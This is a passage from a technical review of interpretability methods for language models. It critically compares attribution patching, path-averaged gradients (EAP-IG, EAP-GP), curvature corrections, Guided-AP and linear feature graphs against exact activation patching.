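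The saving changes what the score means. In the earlier example of a product $u \cdot w$, where patching either feature alone changes nothing, the gradient at the joint midpoint gave each feature a score of ½. The average gradient along the joint path is also ½, however many steps are used. In general, the leading error is half of the interaction between the feature and everything else that moved with it, the same as for a single gradient at the joint midpoint. Averaging along the joint path handles saturation better than a single joint gradient does, but its scores still include the interactions.

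In exchange, the scores of one layer are complete, meaning that they add up to the difference between the two prompts' metrics. This holds when all the features and error terms of a residual stream move together at every token position, because the activations then go from one prompt's values to the other's. Both metrics are already known, so comparing their difference with the sum of the scores tests whether the number of steps is large enough, with almost no extra computation. This test has the same weakness that Sotoudeh and Thakur found.

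When components interact, scores that sum to their joint effect cannot all equal the components' exact individual effects. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, replaced ten components of a three-billion-parameter model, first one at a time and then all together. The individual effects on their output metric added up to about 20.3, but the joint effect was 8.5.

### Moving the whole input

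In 2024, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which scores edges between attention heads and MLPs. They blend the token embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions and run the model on each blend. One backward pass per blend gives the gradients at the inputs of all components. An edge's score is the gradient at the receiving component's input, averaged over the blends, times the change in the sending component's output between the two prompts.

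Every activation changes as the input moves, so each gradient comes from a state in which nothing has its original value. In the earlier example, the metric is the product $a \cdot b$, with $a$ going from 1 to 3 and $b$ from 2 to 5. Patching $a$ alone changes the metric by 4. If $a$ and $b$ both move in a straight line as the input changes, the average gradient for $a$ is the average of $b$, which is 3.5, so the score for $a$ is 7. Patching $b$ alone changes the metric by 3, but the score for $b$ is 6. The two scores add up to 13, the full change in the metric from 2 to 15.

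A gap can also arise without interactions, because an activation in a later layer does not generally move in a straight line when the input does. Suppose the activation is $t^2$, where $t$ is the fraction of the way the input has moved, and the metric is the square of the activation. Patching the activation from 0 to 1 changes the metric by 1. The gradient is twice the activation, or $2t^2$, so the score approaches ⅔, the average gradient over the path, as the number of steps grows. The score is too low because equal steps in the input sample small activations, where the gradient is small, more often than large ones.

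The general definition of a path integral corrects for this. As Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, explain, it multiplies each gradient by the speed of the input at that point of the path. If $\gamma(t)$ is the point reached after a fraction $t$ of the path and $\partial_i f$ is the derivative of the output with respect to input $i$, the score is

$$\int_0^1 \gamma_i'(t)\; \partial_i f\big(\gamma(t)\big)\, dt .$$

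The factor $\gamma_i'(t)$ is the rate at which input $i$ changes along the path. EAP-IG replaces it with the total change. This is correct for the embeddings, which move in a straight line, but usually not for later activations, so completeness holds for the embeddings and can fail at every later layer.

| What moves | What one feature's score approaches with many steps | Forward and backward passes for $N$ steps |
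|---|---|---|
| One feature | Its exact effect | $N$ for each feature |
| One dictionary's features and error terms | Its effect plus a share of its interactions with the rest of the dictionary | $N$ for each dictionary |
| The token embeddings | No patching effect of any single component | $N$ in total |

The last column shows why EAP-IG is appealing. On a name-completion task in GPT-2 Small, Zhang and colleagues timed it at 49.7 seconds with five steps, against 12.6 seconds for a single gradient. They write the EAP-IG formula as if the path ran through the sending component's own activation. But a separate path for each of the model's 156 heads and MLPs would take 780 forward and backward passes per prompt pair instead of five, which could not be done in 49.7 seconds.

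Zhao and colleagues found a case where EAP-IG scores and exact patches disagree. They looked for components that make a model overstate its confidence in a wrong answer. The original prompt contains the model's own wrong answer, and the other prompt has the correct answer in its place. Their metric is the average logit of high-confidence numbers minus that of low-confidence ones. With five steps on Llama-3.2-3B, EAP-IG ranked several MLPs in the earliest layers among the top ten components, and it ranked MLP 0 second on two of the three question sets. When they patched these MLPs one at a time on two of the sets, most had no effect.

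Zhao and colleagues conclude that these MLPs only pass on a signal and do not cause the behaviour. Another possible explanation is that they patched only at the last token, while an early MLP may act at the answer tokens, where the two prompts differ. Patching such an MLP at the last token would show no effect even if its score were exactly right. The result is consistent with the argument that EAP-IG does not estimate single patching effects, but it can't separate the two explanations.

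### The accuracy test on Pythia-70M

In their comparison with exact patches on 30 prompts, Marks and colleagues also tested path averages on dictionary features, with the model's output as the target. Averaging gradients over ten steps largely corrected the underestimates that single gradients gave in the layer 0 MLP and the early residual stream. Marks and colleagues describe the improvement as significant but give no error figure for either method.

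The layer 0 MLP's dictionary also uses only 5 active features per token on average, while the dictionaries of the later MLPs use between 69 and 160. Each feature therefore carries a much larger part of the layer's output, so changing one changes the activation a lot, and Nanda expected linear estimates to fail for large changes. This does not explain the errors in the early residual stream, whose dictionaries use more than 50 features per token. The distance to the output may matter more there, since a change passes through nearly all of the model's nonlinear steps.

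The test also supports the joint path, because it compares the averages with the exact effects of single nodes. If features in the same layer had interacted strongly, the averages would have differed from those effects no matter how many steps they used. The two prompts in a pair differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, so most features have similar values in both runs.

Estimating effects is harder when there is only one prompt and the replacement value is zero. Every active dictionary feature then goes to zero at once, so the activation at the far end of the path is unlike anything that text produces. Marks and colleagues use this variant for their classifier and for the behaviours they found by clustering text, but they report no accuracy test for it.

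### Letting the gradient choose the path

Zhang and colleagues argue that straight paths introduce error. For one edge of GPT-2 Small on the name-completion task, they found that the gradient was close to zero in the first and last fifths of the path. In their view, points in these flat regions make the score insensitive to the input and the resulting circuit less faithful. Their method, EAP-GP, is meant to avoid these regions.

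The path starts at the original value $a_0$ of the sending component. Let $G(\gamma)$ be the model's output when this component has the value $\gamma$. At each step the method computes how to change $\gamma$ so that the output gets closer to the output for the replacement value $a_1$, and moves a distance of one unit in that direction:

$$\gamma_{j+1} = \gamma_j - \frac{h_j}{\lVert h_j \rVert}, \qquad h_j = \nabla_\gamma \big\lVert G(\gamma_j) - G(a_1)\big\rVert^2 .$$

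The score is the average gradient of the metric over the $k$ points of this path, multiplied by the difference between the two values. Zhang and colleagues use $k = 5$.

Flat regions do not bias the average gradient along a straight path for one activation, because the metric hardly changes there and their contribution should be small. In the sigmoid example, most of the path is flat and ten points still give −0.994. Flat regions do require more points, because the few that fall on the steep part have to represent it well.

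The rule for choosing the path also changes what the score measures. When one component moves alone, the integral of the gradient along a path depends only on its endpoints, if each gradient is multiplied by the actual movement at that point. A bent path would then give the same total as a straight one and could change only how the total is divided among parts of the activation, such as its features. EAP-GP instead multiplies by the straight difference between the endpoints, so its score is not the integral along either path.

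Starting from a score of 6 on the sigmoid, the printed rule's first five steps lead to 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The average slope at these points times the full change of −12 is −0.89. Ten steps end at −4 and give −1.18, although the weight can fall by at most 1. This happens because the path samples the steep part of the curve but leaves out most of the flat part, and multiplying by −12 applies the average slope of the sampled points to the whole change.

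Under the printed rule, the path would stop at any value that gives the same output as the replacement value, not necessarily at the replacement value itself. Zhang and colleagues say that with two steps the method averages the gradients at the original and replaced inputs, so their code may fix the end point even though the formulas don't.

They judged the method by the circuits it produces rather than by comparing its scores with exact effects. They kept the edges with the highest absolute scores, replaced the values on all other edges with those from the other prompt, and measured circuit faithfulness on six tasks in GPT-2 Small, Medium and XL. The edges connect attention heads and MLPs, and the target is always the output.

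On name completion in GPT-2 Small, with 2.5% of the edges left, EAP-GP preserved 80.1% of the model's performance, compared with 62.4% for EAP-IG and 56.9% for a single gradient. This is the largest gain Zhang and colleagues advertise, but their full results include a larger one on subject-verb agreement with 1% of the edges, where EAP-GP reached 36.7% and EAP-IG 13.8%.

EAP-GP's advantage over EAP-IG is less consistent than the summary suggests. EAP-GP was ahead in 34 of the 42 combinations of task and circuit size in GPT-2 Small. On name completion with 1% of the edges, EAP-IG was slightly ahead. On the task of naming a later year, EAP-GP scores 99.8% and EAP-IG 97.6% in one table, but 99.0% and 99.5% in the full results for the same circuit size. In GPT-2 XL, the two methods differ by less than three points in most cases on name completion and subject-verb agreement. Only the task of naming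 a category, such as "relatives" for "second cousins", still shows gains of up to 14 points.

EAP-GP took 232.5 seconds on name completion, nearly five times as long as EAP-IG and 18 times as long as a single gradient. Each point on its path needs an extra forward and backward pass to find the direction of the next step.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of steps from 3 to 20. Four or five steps were enough, and more sometimes lowered faithfulness. They attribute this to unstable gradients near the end of the path and to selecting edges by absolute score, which can admit edges that harm performance. The EAP-GP path changes with the number of steps, whereas an average over a straight path approaches a fixed value as steps are added. The EAP-GP score may still be useful for ranking edges for a small circuit, but its size should not be read as the size of an effect.

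### Path averages in circuits of features

Since 2024, studies that build circuits from dictionary features have differed in how they take the gradient. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) kept the ten-step average. It studied sentences that mislead a reader at first, such as "After the politician signed the bill", where "the bill" may turn out to be the subject of the next clause. It estimated effects on the model's output, measured as the probability of a comma or full stop minus the probability of "was".

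Hanna and Mueller used zero as the replacement value throughout, so the accuracy test on prompt pairs does not cover their setting. Their printed formula sums eleven gradients, including both ends, and divides by ten, which would make every score 10% too large for a metric with constant slope. The text describes a plain mean, so this is probably a notation error.

Their circuits in Pythia-70M had 65 features and a faithfulness of 3.48 for one sentence type, and 155 features and a faithfulness of 0.20 for another, where 1 would match the full model. Hanna and Mueller conclude that the circuits leave out important features and estimate that a value near 1 would take many hundreds of features. These figures are weak evidence about the gradient estimates, since the threshold for including a feature also determines how much is missing.

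Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) say in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* that they estimate effects with attribution patching, which uses a single gradient. They studied how Gemma-1 2B, which is about 30 times the size of Pythia-70M, infers a task from examples such as "hot → cold, big → small". They searched only layers 10 to 17 of the model's 18, partly because the early layers mostly process single tokens and partly because estimated effects were less accurate there. In Pythia-70M, a path average helped most in the early layers.

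Kharlapenko and colleagues measured the links between features by intervening directly. They had found features in layer 11 that detect which task the examples show, and features in layer 12 that are active when the model is about to carry out the task. They removed the directions of the layer 11 features, held the attention patterns fixed and measured how far the values of the layer 12 features fell. The drop was substantial for most tasks and weak for two. Because the attention patterns were fixed, the measurement excludes any effect from changes in where the heads attend.

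Exact patching takes less compute than a path average when the two features are close together. With 16 active features in each of two neighbouring dictionaries, a ten-step path average takes 160 backward passes through the layer between them, while exact patching takes 16 forward passes.

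## Correcting a single-point estimate with curvature or a few exact tests

A path average replaces the single gradient with many. One can also keep the gradient at the original value and estimate the error this causes. Zhang and Wang do this with the curvature term, the next term of the Taylor expansion. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) presents Guided-AP, which instead patches a few components exactly and uses the errors found there to correct the estimates for the rest.

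### Computing the curvature term

In the Taylor expansion given earlier, the error of attribution patching is the curvature term $\tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T} H \delta$ plus a remainder, where $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric $m$ at the original value $a$. Adding the curvature term to the gradient estimate leaves only the remainder, which is of third order and above in $\delta$. If the second derivatives change by at most $L_3$ per unit of distance along the patch, the remainder is at most $L_3\lVert\delta\rVert^3/6$.

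For a residual stream with 768 dimensions, $H$ has about 590,000 entries, but the correction needs only the number $\delta^{\mathsf T} H\delta$. After a forward pass, a backward pass computes the gradient $\nabla m$ and records the operations that produced it. A second backward pass differentiates the dot product of this gradient and the fixed vector $\delta$ with respect to $a$, which gives the Hessian-vector product $H\delta$. The dot product of $H\delta$ and $\delta$ is then $\delta^{\mathsf T} H\delta$. On Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang measured 2.2 seconds per prompt with the correction and 0.8 seconds without it.

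To test the bound on the remainder, they estimated $L_3$ for attention heads from three points along each patch. The bound held for 82% of head-prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. The bound can fail because three points along one direction may miss the fastest change in curvature. In GPT-2, the failures were concentrated in layer 0, where $L_3$ was far higher than in the middle layers.

### When the correction is too small or too large

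In the saturated attention example, a patch moves a score from 6 to −6 and the attention weight falls by 0.995. The gradient at 6 gives an estimate of −0.030. The second derivative there is −0.00245, and multiplying it by half the squared change in score (72) adds −0.177. The corrected estimate is −0.206, about a fifth of the true effect.

The curvature at 6 measures how the slope changes close to 6, where the sigmoid is nearly flat. The slope is about 100 times steeper by the time the score reaches 0, then falls again, and a parabola fitted at 6 can't match that rise and fall. Adding more terms doesn't help, because the Taylor series around 6 converges only for moves shorter than about 6.8, and this move has length 12. The third-order term brings the estimate to −0.906, which looks good, but the fourth takes it to −2.96.

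The correction can also make an estimate worse. If the score starts at 1 and goes to −6, the weight falls by 0.729. The gradient at 1 predicts −1.376, and the curvature term adds −2.226, for a total of −3.60. This happens because the correction applies the sigmoid's sharp curvature at 1 to the whole move.

Zhang and Wang's remedy is to split the patch into $K$ equal steps and correct each one:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\nabla m(a_k)\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^{\mathsf T}H(a_k)\,\delta\right],\qquad a_k = a + \frac{k}{K}\,\delta.$$

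The bound on the remainder falls to $L_3\lVert\delta\rVert^3/(6K^2)$. On the move from 6 to −6, two steps give −1.56, three give −0.869 and five give −0.991.

Without the curvature terms, this sum is a path average that includes the original end and leaves out the replacement end. The curvature terms cancel the leading error of that average, so the error shrinks as $1/K^2$ instead of $1/K$. Placing the points at the midpoints of the intervals gives the same rate with only one gradient per step, and the leading error is a quarter as large for the same number of steps. Ten backward passes are enough for either five corrected steps or ten midpoints. With ten midpoints, the leading error is 16 times smaller than with five corrected steps, and the estimate on the sigmoid is −0.9953, compared with an exact value of −0.9951. In theory, then, the multi-step correction is no more accurate than a well-placed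 path average.

### Accuracy against exact patching

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1). The tasks were completing a name, naming a later year, and completing a fact. For name completion they swapped the names, and for the other two tasks they replaced one early token with a random one. The metric was the log probability of the correct next token, so all the results concern effects on the output.

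Their main measure, top-5 error, is the average absolute error of the estimates for the five attention heads with the largest exact effects, divided by the range of the exact effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five corrected steps | Path average, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
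| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-2 Small, later year | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | not run |

One correction lowered the error in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task. The exception was name completion in Pythia-410M, where the error rose from 22% to 47%. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches too large for the expansion to be accurate, as in the sigmoid example that starts at 1. Splitting the patch into five steps reduced the error to 18%.

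The path averages in the table move one head at a time. At ten backward passes per head, they and the five-step correction were statistically tied on seven of the nine tasks where Zhang and Wang ran both. The five-step correction did better on the other two, by 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points.

The large errors on fact completion are hard to explain by linearization. A path average for one head approaches the exact effect as the number of points grows, which is why Zhang and Wang treat it as the ceiling on accuracy. Yet its error on facts is 32 to 64%, and the error of the five-step correction is within half a percentage point of that each time. Because the two approximations agree so closely, both have probably converged, but to something other than the exact patches used as the reference. Adding points did not reduce the error on name completion in Pythia-410M either, where the path average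 had an error of 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35. The remaining error may come from some other difference between the estimates and the exact patches, perhaps in the set-up or in numerical precision. These rows are therefore weak evidence of how well curvature corrects a gradient.

Zhang and Wang also tested Integrated Hessians, which Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee designed to measure interactions between a network's inputs. Its errors were 1.5 to 13.9 percentage points higher than those of the five-step correction. Zhang and Wang explain that it gives $\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta$ a weight of ¼, where a Taylor correction needs ½. The weight is too low because of how they combined the terms. The original formula for a variable's effect on itself also includes an average of the gradient, which supplies the missing quarter. GIM, the modified gradient of Edin and colleagues, had a higher top-5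 error than attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. In a smaller comparison on Pythia-410M, it lowered the error over all heads from 4.4% to 2.6%, so it seems to improve the estimates for typical heads and worsen them for the most important ones.

### Whether the error is local

For typical components, the size of the error depends strongly on what one patches. Zhang and Wang report these median relative errors:

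| Component | Models | Attribution patching | One correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head outputs | four | 4.1–7.4% | 0.5–1.3% |
| Neurons before the activation function | three | 32.8–35.4% | 11.7–15.6% |
| Neurons after the activation function | two | 4.3–6.2% | 4.0–6.1% |
| Residual stream | two | 42.1–45.4% | 13.6–14.2% |

Zhang and Wang's claim that most of the error comes from the downstream network does not fit the figures for neurons. Patching a neuron before or after its activation function has the same exact effect and involves the same downstream network, but taking the gradient after the function instead of before it cuts the median error from 33–35% to 4–6%. Most of the error in the estimate for the neuron's input therefore comes from the activation function, and the rest of the network accounts for a few percent.

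Their main evidence for the claim is the curvature comparison already mentioned, with its ratios of 2 to 66 and a correlation of 0.04. By the chain rule, the full curvature with respect to a neuron's input $z$ is

$$\frac{d^2 m}{dz^2} = m'(f(z))\,f''(z) + m''(f(z))\,f'(z)^2,$$

where $f$ is the activation function and $m'$ and $m''$ are derivatives of the metric with respect to the neuron's output. The activation function's share is the whole first term. Zhang and Wang compared the left side with $f''(z)$ alone, which leaves out the factor $m'$, the metric's sensitivity to this neuron. The ratio then depends on the units of the metric: measuring log probability in bits instead of nats would raise it by 44%. And because $m'$ varies from neuron to neuron, the correlation can be weak even where the activation function causes nearly all of the curvature. The missing factor may also explain why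 a correction of $\tfrac12 f''(z)\delta^2$ gave errors above 750%. That number isn't an estimate of an effect on the metric.

Kramár and colleagues attributed errors on queries and keys to the adjacent softmax. Zhang and Wang did not patch queries or keys, so both findings can be true. A feature in the residual stream is subject to both the softmax error and errors from further downstream.

### The reliability score

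Zhang and Wang also use the curvature term as a warning sign. Their reliability score is its size relative to the gradient estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\lvert \delta^{\mathsf T} H \delta\rvert}{2\,\lvert \nabla m(a)\cdot\delta\rvert}.$$

A score near 0 suggests that the gradient estimate is accurate, while a score near 1 means that the curvature term is as large as the estimate and could reverse its sign. In the sigmoid example that starts at 6, the score is 6.0, which is high enough to show that the estimate is unreliable, even though the correction recovers only a fifth of the effect. The actual error is 33 times the estimate, so the score can greatly understate the error.

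In name completion, a head in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small detects repeated tokens. Its exact effect was 0.765, the seventh largest in the model, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The reliability score was 1.32.

Zhang and Wang tested how well the score detects estimates with a relative error above 50%, using 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. The score was a weak guide. The area under the ROC curve was 0.70, meaning that a randomly chosen bad estimate had a higher score than a randomly chosen good one 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components and caught 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged ones were bad. The area rose above 0.97 when they excluded the quarter of components with the smallest changes or the smallest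 effects. This exclusion is reasonable because an exact effect close to zero can make the relative error large even when the absolute error is small, but a researcher can't sort by exact effect without patching every component first.

They recommend scoring every component and correcting only those that score above a threshold. On name completion in GPT-2, a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting every component, with 28% of the compute. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 7% of components in Pythia-410M, 15% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19% in Gemma-2-2B. Correcting those components lowered the median error by 10%, 24% and 30%, respectively.

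The selective rule's saving in compute is doubtful, because the score it uses to flag components contains the curvature term. Computing the score takes a Hessian-vector product, after which the correction is one more addition, so skipping it for unflagged components saves only that addition. Zhang and Wang's timing for the rule counts the products for flagged components but omits those needed to decide which components to flag. The rule would make sense if flagged components then received something that takes more compute, such as several corrected steps or an exact patch.

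### One component at a time or all at once

Zhang and Wang call path averages infeasible for models with 8 billion parameters or more. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so ten gradients per head take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, which they estimate at about 25 GPU-days per task. But by their count, the five-step correction also takes ten backward passes per head, and they report results for it on the same model.

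The explanation is in their appendix. They ran the path averages separately for each head, keeping all the others at their original values. For the curvature correction, they describe computing a single Hessian-vector product for all components together and reading off each component's share. The number of passes then doesn't grow with the number of heads, but interactions between components enter the scores, as they do with joint path averages.

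If all components change together, the share of component $i$ is

$$\tfrac12\,\delta_i^{\mathsf T} H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \tfrac12\sum_{j\neq i}\delta_i^{\mathsf T} H_{ij}\,\delta_j .$$

Only the first term is part of the effect of patching $i$ alone, and the sum contains the interactions of $i$ with everything else. In the earlier example of the metric $u \cdot w$, the gradient at the original values correctly gives 0 for each feature, but the joint correction adds ½ to each.

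These interactions can be large. For name completion in Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 heads, Zhang and colleagues compared each head's own curvature with the root of the summed squares of its interactions with the other heads. The median ratio of interactions to curvature was 77. Interactions can cancel when summed, but at that ratio a joint correction would often be mostly interaction.

Zhang and Wang measure compute in backward passes per head, so it is unclear which version produced the accuracy results. If they computed a separate product for each head, the correction takes as much compute as the path averages they ruled out. If they computed one joint product, the corrections include interactions, and the agreement with individual patches would be surprising unless the interactions were small in the models they tested.

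Exact patching is also a better choice than computing a separate Hessian-vector product for each component. Zhang and colleagues timed both on Qwen3-8B. They ran 1,600 exact patches in batches of 16 in 14 seconds and 400 Hessian-vector products one at a time in 52 seconds, so one product took as long as about 15 exact patches. Batching the products might narrow the gap, but each one would still need a backward pass, while an exact patch needs only a forward pass and has no approximation error to correct.

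### A test on dictionary features

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on features in GPT-2 Small. They used 50 name-completion prompts and JumpReLU dictionaries with 24,576 features for the residual stream before layers 5 and 9. About 2,500 features per layer had a measurable effect on the output. The correction lowered the average absolute error by 81% at layer 5 and 86% at layer 9.

The errors were already very small before the correction. The correlation between attribution patching and the exact effects was 0.9999 at layer 5 and 0.9996 at layer 9, and the correction raised both to 1.0000 after rounding. A single gradient at the original value was good enough to rank these features by their effect on the output. This fits Nanda's expectation that changes along one direction of the stream are small enough for a linear estimate. By contrast, the five most important attention heads in the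 same model and task had an average error of 18%.

A correlation depends mostly on the features with the largest effects, so it could be high even if the estimates for weaker features are bad. The test also covers only one small model and leaves out the earliest layers, where Marks and colleagues found that single gradients underestimate feature effects.

Because the target was the output, no encoder threshold lay between the feature and the metric. Zhang and Wang leave the encoder's nonlinearity to future work. When the target is a later feature, a curvature term can't account for crossing the threshold, because the slope of a ReLU or JumpReLU is constant on each side of it. If a patch switches the later feature on, the gradient and the curvature term at the original value are both zero. The reliability score counts as infinite when the gradient estimate is zero, so it would flag every feature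 that is off, but the correction would leave all their estimates at zero. If a patch switches a ReLU feature off by moving its pre-threshold score linearly from 2 to −0.5, the reliability score is 0 although the estimate is wrong by 0.5. A curvature term is more useful for estimating the change in the later feature's pre-threshold score. One can then apply the encoder's rule exactly to the estimated score. That takes an extra backward pass for every later feature.

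### Learning the errors from a few exact patches

Guided-AP uses exact patches to correct gradient estimates and computes only first derivatives. An exact patch gives a component's true effect, and subtracting the gradient estimate from that effect gives the estimate's error. If other components have similar errors, one can correct their estimates without patching those components.

For a single prompt, Zhang and colleagues run 256 exact patches on each MLP layer. They sort the neurons by the size of the gradient estimate, divide them into eight equal groups and patch 64 neurons drawn evenly from the groups. They use the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates. They then correct the estimate for every unpatched neuron by adding the median error of the 64 sampled neurons. They use the median because a few neurons have very large errors, which would distort a mean. On subject-verb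 agreement, for example, the median improved accuracy by 19% and the mean by 10%.

The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. The metric was the logit difference between two answers. Error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute exact effects. Times are per layer. The methods based on derivatives correct only the 256 neurons with the largest estimates.

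| Method | Error, names | Seconds, names | Error, facts | Seconds, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 | 1.83% | 0.3 |
| Exact patches for the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 | 1.73% | 1.3 |
| One curvature correction | 1.32% | 18.7 | 1.76% | 18.7 |
| Five corrected steps | 1.31% | 169 | 1.76% | 169 |
| Path average, eight points | 1.31% | 147 | 1.76% | 147 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 | 1.23% | 1.3 |
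| Exact patches for all neurons | 0 | 125 | 0 | 53 |

Path averages for single components can be computed on a model with 9 billion parameters, but both this method and the five corrected steps took longer for 256 neurons than exact patching took for the whole layer. The three derivative methods have almost the same error because nearly all of it comes from the thousands of neurons they don't correct.

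On 100 prompts for each of three tasks, Guided-AP had 17 to 26% less error than spending the same time on exact patches for the largest estimates. On Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the reduction was 11 to 24%. But attribution patching was already within 2% on Gemma, and both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the gain is in the accuracy of the many small effects.

A correction based on a few exact tests needs a representative sample. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the 256 neurons with the largest estimates and used it to correct the rest, the error nearly doubled on two of the three Gemma tasks.

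Part of the shared error may come from rounding. Every exact effect is a patched result minus the same unpatched result, so a rounding error in the unpatched run shifts all the effects equally, and a common correction would absorb it. Zhang and colleagues recomputed the final logits in double precision and compared the same estimates with these more precise values. Guided-AP's advantage fell from 17% to 10% on name completion in Gemma-2-9B and from 11% to 4% on subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-14B, but it remained positive on every task.

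Guided-AP learns a separate correction for each component across many prompts for the same task. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They made 1,600 exact patches on 50 prompts, then added each head's average error to its average estimate on 100 new prompts. On fact completion, this cut the error of the average effects by 75 to 79% without any patches on the new prompts, but on name completion in Qwen2.5-7B it raised the error by 52%. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. They chose which heads to patch on each prompt by the size of the estimate, so the averaged errors could differ from a head's typical error.

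They also used the learned errors to decide which heads to patch exactly on new prompts. This requires the size of the error, not its sign, because a head whose error alternates between +1 and −1 has an average error of zero but still needs checking. Learning these sizes takes compute up front, and at the smallest budget of patches it took an estimated 1,900 to 24,000 prompts to make up for it. For 100 prompts, patching the heads with the largest estimates was always better.

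Zhang and colleagues suggest sparse features as a next test. For effects on the output, the features active on a prompt could replace neurons. For effects on a later feature, a shared correction would probably fail. Most later features are off both before and after a patch, so the median error is exactly zero, but the few features that the patch switches on have large errors. The gradient estimates for these few features are zero, so a rule that picks the largest estimates to patch would never select them.

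## Holding nonlinear steps fixed or changing their gradient rules

Path averages, curvature terms and exact tests are meant to improve the estimate without changing the model. The alternative is to change the model so that the linearization point matters less. If every step between two features is linear, the slope is the same everywhere, so a single gradient gives the exact effect of any change. Some researchers get close to this by replacing the MLPs with transcoders and holding the attention weights and normalization scales at their values on one prompt. Others leave the forward pass alone and change only the backward pass's gradient rules.

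### A linear graph of features

In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built a linear computation graph for GPT-2 Small. They replaced the MLPs with transcoders and trained sparse autoencoders on the token embeddings and attention outputs. Every vector that enters the residual stream is then a sum of feature directions plus an error term.

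Suppose feature $i$ has value $f_i$ and direction $v_i$, and the encoder of a later transcoder feature $j$ multiplies the stream by the row $e_j$. At the same token, feature $i$ adds $f_i\,(e_j \cdot v_i)$ to feature $j$'s score. Apart from the normalization scale, the factor $e_j \cdot v_i$ depends only on trained weights, so it is the same on every prompt. For a feature at token $p$ that reaches token $t$ through an attention head, the contribution is

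$$A_{tp}\, f_i\; e_j \cdot (W_O W_V v_i),$$

where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the matrices that compute the head's value vectors and its output. The attention weight $A_{tp}$ depends on the prompt, but once one fixes it at its observed value, the expression is linear in $f_i$. One forward and one backward pass give the contributions of all earlier features to one target.

Ge and colleagues used this to explain single features inside the model, which few other studies have measured. One of their target features, in the attention output of layer 1, is active inside square brackets. In a text of the form "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", its main source is a feature in the layer 0 MLP that responds to opening brackets, which contributes 104% of the target's value at the token "1", 103% at "2" and 314% at "3". The figures can exceed 100% because other contributions are negative, mostly from a feature for closing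 brackets. On average, 84% of the positive contribution passes through a single attention head.

One method for finding a small circuit stops the gradient at any feature whose score falls below a threshold during the backward pass, so discarded features pass no attribution back to earlier features. On 20 name-completion prompts, this preserved more of the output logit than discarding features after the backward pass, for circuits with the same number of features.

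Ge and colleagues test a circuit without intervening on the model. In a linear graph, the contributions of all the starting nodes add up to the target's value, so the sum over the nodes kept in the circuit gives the share of the target that the circuit accounts for. They see this as an advantage because backup heads can't distort a test that removes nothing. But the sum describes only the modified model, so it would be just as high even if changing one of the features in GPT-2 itself had a quite different effect from the one the modified model predicts.

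### Edges in circuit tracing

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. It used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A model often strengthens the same signal over successive layers, and a single cross-layer feature can represent all of that. On one prompt about capital cities, the graph from ordinary transcoders contained a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer.

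Running the 18-layer model with transcoder features in place of its MLPs gave the same most likely next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. Each prompt therefore gets its own version of the model, which uses the attention weights and normalization denominators from the original run and adds the transcoders' errors back as constants. On that prompt, all its activations and outputs equal those of the original model.

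The edge from a source feature $s$ with value $a_s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\,\ell} \cdot J^{\blacktriangledown}_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, e_t .$$

The vector $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is what the source writes to layer $\ell$ per unit of its value, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder row. The Jacobian $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ comes from a backward pass through the original model that blocks the gradient at the MLP outputs, the attention weights and the normalization denominators. The gradient then flows only through the residual stream and the value vectors that heads copy from token to token. The edges into a feature add up to its score before the threshold, so setting the source to zero changes the target's score by $-A_{s \to t}$ along these paths, which is the direct effect. To get the change in the target's value, one must still apply the encoder's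 threshold.

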